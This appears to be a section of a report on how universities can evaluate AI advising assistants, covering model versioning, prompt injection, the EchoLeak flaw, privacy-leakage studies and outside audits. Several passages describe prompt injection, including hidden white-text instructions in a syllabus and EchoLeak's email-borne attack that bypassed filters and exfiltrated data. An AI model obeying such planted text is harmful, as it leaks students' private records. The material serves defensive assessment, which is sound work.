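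Staying on an old version also carries a security risk. Newer models and their tools may have better defences against prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text in a document or web page and wrongly treats it as instructions. Google included "advanced prompt injection detection" when it brought its tool for operating a computer to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advised customers to move to active models for the best support and reliability. Neither company gives figures in these sources for how much safer the newer models are, so the risk of staying on an old version is hard to weigh against the risk of an untested update.

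Pinning a model version also keeps its faults. A customer pinned to the version before OpenAI's April 2025 update would have avoided the flattery, but anyone pinned to the updated version would have had it until they switched. The university should therefore let the vendor make urgent security fixes immediately, as long as the vendor reports them and repeats the tests soon afterwards.

### Yearly reviews and frequent releases

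A vendor needs to complete the HECVAT only once a year, while providers now release models every few weeks. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 in early September. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, according to endoflife.date, a website that tracks software versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* also has entries for 2, 4 and 5 November, although these cover telephone calls, image generation and security research, which an advising assistant might never use.

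A vendor may keep an approved product on the old model after a new one is released. But if a vendor had named Gemini 3.5 Flash on a questionnaire in May, the answer would have been wrong by 8 October, when Google began redirecting requests for that model to version 3.6.

Asking how the vendor handles a new model can give a reviewer information that stays useful for longer. In Purdue's sample answer, a team freezes the current version until a new one passes a test. This is a good policy as long as the provider keeps the current version available. The university and the vendor have to finish testing before the provider retires it, and the timing may be awkward. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, so a US university whose assistant depends on that model has to test the replacement around final exams and the winter break.

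## How an AI assistant can expose data it is allowed to read

An AI assistant can show private information to the wrong person even if its model never changes. It already has access to the records it works with, so it can expose one of them while the encryption, access limits and logs all work as the vendor promised. By contrast, the thief who copied PowerSchool's student records first had to get through a badly protected login.

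### Four routes for one letter

Suppose a university's disability office has written a letter confirming that a student has epilepsy and may take fewer courses than usual. The letter is among the documents the advising assistant can search.

An ordinary search by an AI assistant could expose a letter that mentions a student's epilepsy. Suppose someone saved a copy years ago in a folder that all staff can open, which did little harm because nobody had a reason to look there. Now a lecturer asks the assistant why the student is taking only two courses. The software searches everything the lecturer has permission to open, finds the letter and gives it to the model, which mentions epilepsy in its answer. The access check worked correctly, but the folder should not have been open to all staff.

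The software may also check only one person's permissions when several people's matter. If an adviser asks it to draft an email to the student's project group, it retrieves documents that the adviser is allowed to open, even though the group will read the email. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the software should check the permissions of everyone involved.

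An outsider could get at the letter through prompt injection. Suppose a transfer applicant submits a syllabus containing hidden instructions for an AI system, perhaps in white text on a white page. When an adviser asks the assistant to compare the syllabus with the degree rules, the model may follow the applicant's instructions as if the adviser had written them and look up the letter. Microsoft (2025) explains that this can happen because the software combines the user's request and the outside text into one input.

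Training can also expose data. If the vendor trains a model on old advising emails, one of which quoted the letter, the model may repeat the quotation to someone who never had access to the folder. The folder's permissions don't apply to what a model has learned, and deleting the letter doesn't remove the quotation from the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* warns that such leaks can happen during routine work as well as in a deliberate attack.

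Finally, the assistant could send the information out through a connected tool, for example by booking an appointment called "epilepsy review" in a calendar other people can see. If it is following an attacker's hidden instructions, the attacker chooses where the information goes. Microsoft's list of ways the information can leave includes tools that publish or send text, links the user clicks, and images the user's browser automatically fetches from the attacker's server.

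A thief usually has to combine these routes. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from untrusted people and can send data out. Removing any one of the three would stop the applicant's attack, but access to private data was enough for the lecturer's innocent question to expose it.

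### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found all three conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

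The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot could retrieve that email along with the organisation's material, follow the instructions, and put private data into a request that the attacker could see. The employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past a Microsoft filter for injected instructions and a measure that removes links.

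According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched. Copilot's permission checks did not prevent this because Copilot was allowed to read all of that data on the employee's behalf. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an email from an outsider "should not be able to relate to privileged data".

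Microsoft confirmed the flaw and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). These scores measure how serious an attack could be, and Microsoft reported that nobody had used the flaw against customers. Aim Labs has a reason to make such attacks sound alarming because it sells protection against them, but Microsoft's confirmation supports Aim Labs' main finding.

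A vendor review would have been very unlikely to reveal EchoLeak. An accountant could have tested Copilot's access limits in March 2025 and correctly reported that they worked. Customers could not fix the flaw, because it was in software on Microsoft's servers. They could have reduced their exposure by using settings Aim Labs mentions, which make Copilot ignore outside email or keep it away from labelled documents. But Aim Labs thinks most organisations were probably at risk under the default settings. A university should therefore check how it has set up an assistant as well as what the vendor's product can do.

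Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June 2026, describes a later flaw of the same kind as EchoLeak, which could have let an outsider obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and recorded no exploitation of it.

### How often hidden instructions work in tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 AI models by planting instructions in material the models were reading. The models' tasks included sorting email, handling health or financial information, writing software and operating web pages. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of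 it.

In one scenario, a user asked the assistant for urgent emails, and an attacker controlled the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. In a successful attack, the assistant marked a message about an important contract deadline as read, left it out of the summary, and otherwise answered normally.

About 3% of all attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Scenarios in which the model used tools, which most resemble an advising assistant's work, had the highest overall success rate, 4.8%. The study has co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did comparatively well, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking.

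An attacker does not need to know which model a vendor uses. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded only against weaker models were much less likely to work on the strong ones.

Newer models resist these attacks better. In a separate test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own test of 129 browser scenarios, none of the attacks on Opus 5 worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside test of hidden instructions.

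OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were also harder to mislead through chat than through documents and tools. The largest version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives 2.94% and 3.32% for the other two versions on hidden attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank one against the other.

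A vendor may also be using a much older model. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models that were writing compliance documents. Attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% of the time on GPT-4o, one version of which is still available. Sonnet 5 still had an average failure rate of 10.7% across all attack types, so a model that resists data extraction may be more vulnerable to other attacks.

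Once the vendor has named its model, a reviewer can look for published prompt injection results, but some providers publish very little. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 models, and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

Vendors can add their own defences, such as Microsoft's Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested a defence of this kind against planted text that alters the user's task. The attacks' success rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 18.6% for Sonnet 4, but stayed at about 17% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The defence did not make the models worse at ordinary tasks, but the attacks did. Without the defence, Sonnet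 4.5 completed 98.9% of tasks when it was not attacked and 89.6% when it was.

Some defences depend on the licence a university buys. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) began quarantining emails when it was confident they contained instructions for AI assistants. It turned this on by default, but only for customers with certain higher-priced plans.

### From an attack rate to real incidents

A laboratory rate measures one part of a longer calculation:

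expected leaks = attacks that reach the assistant × share that mislead the model × share in which data gets out

If 200 malicious documents reached an assistant in a year, 2% of them misled the model and nothing stopped the data from getting out, the university could expect four leaks, compared with none if nobody sent a malicious document. The tests estimate only the share of malicious documents that mislead the model, and nobody has good figures for how many attacks a university's assistant faces.

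An attack's success rate depends heavily on the task and the attacker's persistence. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. A vendor that quotes "0%" should explain what the model was doing and how many attempts the attackers had.

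Anyone who can send email can easily repeat an attack. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a success rate of 8.5% per attempt would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At 0.5%, the attacker would need 139 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attacks never succeed on some tasks and succeed repeatedly on others, but a low success rate per attempt is still little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

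Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange, and caution that they don't measure how often real attacks happen. The competition was easier than a real attack because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess both. But "upper bound" is too strong, because better attackers exist. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's own copy of the competition, compared with 13% for human attackers.

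How researchers count successful attacks can also raise or lower the reported rates. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model calls a function that would leak data, even if the system would have stopped the data from leaving. This suits a study of the model but overstates the danger of a well-protected product. *INFUSE* (2026) used a single AI model to judge its attacks, and a comparison with human markers showed that the model tended to miss successful ones, which lowers the measured rate. A committee of judges agreed with the humans much more closely.

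There is little evidence from actual use. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed by EchoLeak, which is mildly reassuring, but a successful theft can leave few traces. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research tool when connected to Gmail. The data left from the provider's systems, so the request might not have appeared in the customer's own security records. A university would have needed the provider's logs to notice the attack.

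Surveys by security companies do not fill this gap. In one by Delinea, which sells identity security, 87% of IT and security leaders reported that they had experienced or suspected an incident in which an AI tool read more sensitive data than its task required. The question combines suspected and confirmed incidents, and a tool can read too much data without leaking any. *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that 99.7% of these leaders had a formal policy on what data AI tools may access, but only about 51% had systems that checked access against it in real time. The exact figures deserve little weight, but plausibly more organizations write such policies than enforce them.

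### Limits that a contract can fix

Universities can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting what data the assistant can access, for example by using software that fetches only the logged-in student's record. The best argument for applying vendor risk assessment to AI services is that it gives universities a chance to replace a promise about how the assistant will behave with such a safeguard.

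Microsoft similarly distinguishes between two kinds of defence. Probabilistic defences, such as Spotlighting, make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does, for example by blocking images from unknown sites. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where available, and designs its products assuming that some injected instructions will get through. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limiting what assistants can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions.

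For the advising assistant, a contract could set the following limits.

| Route | What the contract could require | How the university could check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The assistant cannot search disability, health or disciplinary files | Add an invented letter and look for it from several test accounts |
| Hidden instructions | The assistant cannot open private records while handling a document from outside | Have it read a harmless test document, then request a private record |
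| Training | Neither the vendor nor the provider trains a model on university data | Ask for evidence from both, since the university can't test this itself |
| Connected tools | The assistant can draft messages, but only a person can send them, and it cannot load content from unapproved sites | Try to send a message to an unapproved address |
| All four | The vendor logs every document retrieved and every tool request, and gives the university access | Compare the log with a set of test conversations |

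Most of these checks take minutes and do not require judging the quality of the assistant's answers. They also give a reviewer something specific to request when a vendor answers "yes" to the HECVAT's question about tool limits. The second limit would have blocked an attack like EchoLeak even if nobody had known about the flaw, although it would make the assistant less convenient.

The limits on what an assistant can read are software and can fail. Microsoft recommends controlling what Copilot reads with sensitivity labels and data loss prevention rules, which block the use of labelled material. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that from January 2026 a fault let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential even when customers had both controls in place. In a statement that WFMD published, Microsoft said the emails were in users' own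 sent and draft folders. The fault therefore probably revealed little to people who could not already read them. A university could have found this ordinary bug by labelling a test email and asking Copilot about it, which is a good reason to repeat such tests after approval.

Human approval has limits too. It works well if the screen shows exactly what the assistant will send and to whom, but *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* describes attacks that can succeed even when a person reviews both the incoming email and the assistant's output. An adviser who approves 60 drafts a day may also stop reading them closely.

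### When the task needs the private record

Access limits cannot determine what the assistant should write when it needs private information to do its job. Suppose an adviser asks it to email a professor about extra time for the student with epilepsy. The assistant has to read the letter to learn what the disability office approved, but the professor needs to know only about the extra time, not the diagnosis. The adviser may see the letter, the professor is the intended recipient, and the assistant may draft emails, so the draft would pass every check even if it mentioned epilepsy.

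*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in 125 invented workplace tasks, with no attacker. In each task, an assistant had to find information and pass it on to a colleague, manager or outside contact. The material normally contained four items that the recipient needed and four that were inappropriate to share. The researchers measured how many of the needed items reached the recipient and how often the assistant disclosed at least one inappropriate item.

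All nine models disclosed private items, and the more useful models generally leaked more. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest disclosure rate, at 15.8% of tasks, but it shared only 53% of the needed information. GPT-5 shared 93% of the needed information and disclosed private items in 27.8% of tasks. Grok-3 shared 95% and disclosed private items in 50.9% of tasks.

Users could make this worse without meaning any harm. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 disclosed more when the user stressed the importance of the task and asked it to be thorough. When the user also listed places to look, the disclosure rate nearly doubled. Busy advisers often give instructions like these.

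Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced disclosures from 27.8% to 21.3% of tasks, but it also reduced the share of needed information the model passed on from 93% to 81%. A longer instruction to consider who was sending what to whom reduced disclosures by a similar amount, and the model passed on slightly more of the needed information than with the shorter one. The reduction in disclosures could be partly chance because the test had only 125 tasks. The drop in needed information is better established because it was measured over about 500 separate items.

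These rates should not be applied directly to a university. The tasks were artificial, half the items in each were sensitive, and an AI model both simulated the office software and judged the results. Its judgments agreed with those of human judges 83% to 91% of the time. The models tested are also older than today's best. Still, the study is convincing evidence that an assistant can leak information in ordinary work. Larger versions of one model leaked more than smaller ones, so better models may not solve this automatically.

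Even if the letter were removed, the assistant might infer the diagnosis from a reduced course load, a medical absence and a note about flashing lights in a laboratory. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested six models on tasks in which facts from different tools could together reveal something sensitive. The models completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed a sensitive conclusion that the task did not require in 88.6% of them. The disclosure rate is high partly because the tests were built around such combinations. *Permit* (2026) explains that filtering documents and removing sensitive fields from answers can miss this kind of leak, because a model can recombine what remains.

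A university can reduce the problem by giving the assistant less detailed information. The disability office could enter "25% extra time in exams" in a separate field and keep the letter elsewhere. The assistant could then write to the professor without reading the diagnosis, and a reviewer could confirm this by inspecting the field. The same approach would work for many advising tasks, since advisers usually need to know what the university has agreed to, not why.

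Some tasks, such as summarising a student's medical evidence for an appeal panel, need the details. For those, the university would have to test the assistant on invented cases and count the disclosures, as it would count wrong answers. It would also have to have someone read each summary before the panel gets it. It could instead leave that work to staff.

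## What outside auditors of AI systems have been able to check

A university that plants an invented letter and then searches for it is testing its own copy of a product. It learns little about how the provider tested the model, and the staff who chose the product may not look very hard for faults. An outside auditor has less reason to overlook faults and may see more of the product. But few auditors have examined AI systems in use and published what they found.

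### A hiring system in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a recruitment platform the agency buys from an outside company. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), published in August, describes an outside audit of the whole process. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a company that carries out such audits, and the European Union funded the study.

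The audit used about 497,000 of the agency's records, from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired a candidate with a vacancy and showed how far the candidate got. Most also gave the candidate's sex, age, education and country of origin, but none gave their skills or work experience.

Galdón-Clavell followed candidates through seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms and runs the search. TalentClue returns a set of profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. At several points the audit compared groups with this ratio:

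disparate impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most successful group

US guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. European and Spanish law set no such number.

The overall figures looked fair, since women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The shortlists looked different when the audit separated them by job type.

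| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Paying €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Paying more than €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

Women's profiles also went to vacancies with minimum salaries €1,147 lower on average, and the gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were missing from the records. Someone may simply have removed them from the data, but in that case nobody can use the data to check how the agency treats this age group.

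An advising assistant could have a similar problem. It might get 4% of answers wrong overall but 15% wrong for transfer students, whose records are more complicated. Staff who mark a sample of answers should therefore note what kind of student asked each question.

### What the audit could not explain

The auditor found differences between men and women but couldn't determine who or what had caused them. TalentClue did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or whether anyone had tested it for fairness. The matching could even be a plain keyword search, with no machine learning.

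The agency was responsible for much of the other missing evidence. It kept no record of the search terms its analysts chose, the filters they applied or their reasons for leaving people off a shortlist. For example, TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody can now find out how often they did. Employers did not report whom they interviewed or why. The gaps could therefore have come from the platform, the analysts, the candidates who registered or some mixture of these.

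Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies require access to documentation, test results and operating data before they start using such a system. This is sensible, and the operating data may be the easiest to get because the buyer handles much of it. A university could log each question to its advising assistant, the documents the software retrieved, the answer, and any correction by an adviser. An outside auditor could learn a good deal from those logs even if the vendor refused to cooperate.

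Some of the audit's claims are questionable, so a buyer should read an auditor's report as critically as a vendor's questionnaire. The audit argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts do the matching. But one of its charts sorts jobs by the salary of the "role applied to", which suggests that candidates chose at least some of them. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers, but 0.077% of 242 is about 0.2, which is less than one person. The gaps in the table are more likely to be reliable because they are based on far more records. However, one person can appear in many records, so the results are probably less certain than the statistical tests imply.

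The results also depended on which year's data was examined. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell over that period, from about 18% to 9%, but that alone would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved too. As far as the records show, the agency had not deliberately changed anything that would explain this. By the time the audit came out, its newest data was almost four years old.

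### Few audits, and perhaps not typical ones

Barcelona Activa cooperated with a research project and let the auditor publish unflattering results. Organisations that do this are probably more careful, or at least more confident, than most, so other agencies' systems could easily be worse. Those systems could also be better documented, since Barcelona Activa kept sparse records.

Even when the law requires audits, few results may become public. New York City has required employers to have a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers in 2024, and Galdón-Clavell reports that only 5% had posted an audit. Of the audits they found, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with bad results have a motive not to post them, so the 96% can't be taken as the share of hiring tools that are fair.

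The New York rules also cover only the automated tool. In Barcelona, an auditor who compared only the share of women among registered candidates with the share among hired candidates would have found nothing wrong.

### A prototype built on interviews

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have designed a procedure that outside assessors could use on many kinds of AI system. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, call this assurance instead of auditing, because the assessor examines how people built and run the system as well as the results, and suggests improvements along the way. The accounting firm PwC, which could end up selling such work, helped to fund the research, as did the US government's standards institute. The procedure works as follows:

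1. The assessor finds out who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and those the system affects. A ready-made responsibility matrix shows how far each role should be involved at seven stages, from deciding what the AI is for to monitoring it in use.
2. The assessor interviews people in each role, asking most about the stages where the matrix gives them the most responsibility, and collects data, code, models and documents.
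3. Using a maturity scale, the assessor rates each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The way the team worked and the result it achieved get separate ratings.
4. The assessor combines the ratings into one of four overall grades and writes a report with recommendations.

One of the four grades is "inadequate access". This is useful because an assessor who could not see enough has to say so at the top of the report. PowerSchool's SOC 2 report, by contrast, left out the support portal, and readers had to notice the omission themselves.

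Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool that had tagged business documents at a large private company before the company shut it down. They also interviewed seven people about a tool that a public agency was still testing to help it allocate housing assistance.

The interviews revealed problems that no test of the model would have found. The document tool existed partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

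A university could do this part cheaply by interviewing ten advisers about whether they want an AI assistant, and for which tasks, before it asks any vendor to fill out a questionnaire. Kim and colleagues also think early assessments are the best use of a small budget, because problems are easier to fix then and the people who made the decisions haven't yet left.

The trials provide much weaker evidence that the procedure can judge an AI system's behaviour. The researchers collected no data, documents or figures on how well either model performed, so they tested only the interviews. By their own scale, an assessor in that position would arguably have to report inadequate access. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one staff member doubted that such people would understand the questions.

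Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation of the procedure. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could use it. But the researchers had recruited the experts through their own contacts, and none had used the procedure on a real system. One expert thought it suited general-purpose AI less well, and three wanted changes for companies that build on another company's model. Both comments would apply to an advising assistant that a small vendor builds on a large provider's model.

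### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 examine

Universities are much more likely to receive a SOC 2 report than an audit like the one in Barcelona. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for these reports. Accountants use the criteria to evaluate the design and operation of controls, or safeguards, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria*.

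Among the five areas a SOC 2 report can cover, processing integrity is the closest to behaviour, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But the accountant still tests the vendor's controls. If a vendor requires staff to review 50 of its assistant's answers every week, for example, the accountant can check the records to confirm that they did. The report could still be clean if ten of the 50 answers were usually wrong, as long as staff followed the vendor's rule for handling wrong answers.

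AICPA is updating the criteria, and KPMG expects the changes to cover AI among other new technologies. AICPA has also proposed new rules for how vendors describe their systems in these reports, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A&A Focus recap*. A reviewer might learn from a fuller description which models a product uses and who can change them, but not necessarily how often the product is wrong.

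Accountants see AI evaluation as a new line of business. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* presents them as well suited to it but acknowledges that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software. In 2025, Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI* quoted the Canadian accountants' body as saying many firms were still exploring the idea. The AICPA has since partnered on a service that provides assurance for AI systems and agents, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*.

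An agreed-upon procedures report, an older type of engagement, may suit a university better than a SOC 2 report. An accountant carries out specific checks that the client has chosen and reports the results without an overall opinion. In *AI Accuracy*, Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these reports, argues that SOC reports were not built to validate an AI system's accuracy and offers agreed-upon procedures instead. A vendor could, for instance, have an accountant put 500 questions to its assistant and compare the replies with an answer key. The score would be informative only if the vendor hadn't picked easy questions, so the university should ask to see the questions or supply its own.

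ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. ISO describes it as a standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI products, and intends it to make AI responsible, transparent and secure. The text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), covers "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" such a system.

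A company can hold an ISO 42001 certificate without meeting any particular error rate. An auditor may well look at records of how the company tests its models, and a company with no testing routine would probably struggle to get certified. The certificate is therefore useful, though weak, evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for testing. Kim and colleagues class the standard with tools that organisations use mainly to govern themselves. A reviewer who receives the certificate should ask for the latest test results that the management system produced.

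### Four levels of access to a model developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use non-public information to check AI developers' claims about safety and security. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. It excludes companies that only build products on someone else's model, so it would leave out most small vendors that sell to universities.

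Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels. At higher levels, auditors rely less on trust, have more access, and can conclude more about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors can see | Time and cost | What they could still miss | Who could arrange it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model, with some filters switched off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Staff who don't follow the documented rules | A group of universities, if the provider agrees |
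| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Months, $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, or long-running concealment | A large consortium or a public body |
| 3. High | Everything relevant, including all models and their training data, with continuous monitoring | Several years, possibly several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception | A public or industry-wide auditor |
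| 4. Very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Governments, probably several together |

The last column is an inference from the access and cost at each level. A single university could not obtain even the first level from a large model provider. A rich university might be able to afford it, but the provider would also have to hand over internal documents and switch off filters, and it has little need for one university's business.

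The university has more leverage over a small vendor that wants the sale. It could commission something like a level 1 audit of the vendor's own product, with access to the instructions, the logs and a test copy. At the proposal's prices, though, a full level 1 audit would cost six to twelve times the annual fee on a $50,000 contract.

Level 2 would be the most useful to universities. Auditors would rerun a sample of the provider's tests and check that the model they examined was the one customers were using, neither of which a university can do itself. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year, if companies and funders invested enough.

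The proposal describes several ways that even a good audit at one of the lower levels can mislead readers who apply it too widely. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product but not a riskier one. The company may later change the filters or tools around a model without changing the model itself. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that handles chat well gets the ability to send email. And a company may protect its public service well but leave its internal systems exposed. PowerSchool's support portal was a fairly clear example of this last problem.

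### Keeping an audit up to date

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A university that repeats its own tests after each change has accepted the same point. They propose checking different things at different speeds:

- Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year.
- A new model, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review.
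- Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's answers and settings.

Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the service. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone had reviewed it. This would be a big improvement on a SOC 2 report, which stays in the vendor's file long after the vendor has replaced the system it covers.

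It is hard to decide which changes are significant enough to suspend the certificate. If every edit to an instruction suspended it, it would hardly ever be valid. But it would have stayed valid in 2025, when a wrong setting made Claude put Thai characters into English answers, if only a new model could suspend it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. A university could start with the changes most likely to matter to it, such as a new model, a new connected tool or access to a new type of record.

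### Who pays the auditor

In most of these arrangements, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as a warning about auditors who earn much of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors have another reason to be lenient, because a developer can refuse them access to its next model.

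The proposal recommends some familiar safeguards. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, audit firms would avoid depending on one client, and staff would wait before moving between the audit firm and the company. An independent body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

That money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the businesses that use the models. Brundage and colleagues didn't choose among these because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted progress by the end of 2026, however. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an auditor overlooks a serious risk. Universities could contribute as customers, perhaps through the associations that already support the HECVAT.

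Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems, so they stand to gain if it succeeds. Two of them work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, is an early attempt at a single certificate that every buyer could use. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor for the standard, and Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for accountants, announced in May that it had been certified. An insurer that also sells certificates has mixed incentives, because it must pay if a certified product fails but also wants more customers.

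### Three ways to arrange the work

A university that wants evidence of how an AI service behaves could run its own tests, share tests with other universities, or rely on an accredited auditor who reports to every buyer.

| | The university tests its own deployment | Universities pool their tests | An accredited auditor reports to all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The finished product, plus the university's own logs, documents and settings | The same, but for many deployments | Potentially the vendor's and provider's internal records and earlier models |
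| Independence | No tie to the vendor, but staff may want their purchase to look good | Better, since other campuses can check a result | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
| Cost | About 17 hours of marking for 500 answers | Less for each campus, plus some coordination | $300,000 or more in total, but little for each buyer if many share it |
| Timeliness | Within days of a change | Days or weeks, if someone keeps the results current | Often months, unless monitoring is continuous |

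A university has to test its own deployment to find out whether the assistant gives correct advice about its degree rules. An auditor whose report is meant for everyone would have to use a standard setup with a different course catalogue.

Pooling test results works best for faults that many campuses share, such as obeying hidden instructions in a document. Suppose 20 universities use the same version of a product with the same settings, and each runs 150 tests for this fault without a failure. One university's tests can only show that the failure rate is probably below 2%. All 3,000 tests together would lower that limit to 0.1% if they were independent. That limit applies to the average rate across the 20 campuses, so one with a badly configured assistant could still have a much higher rate.

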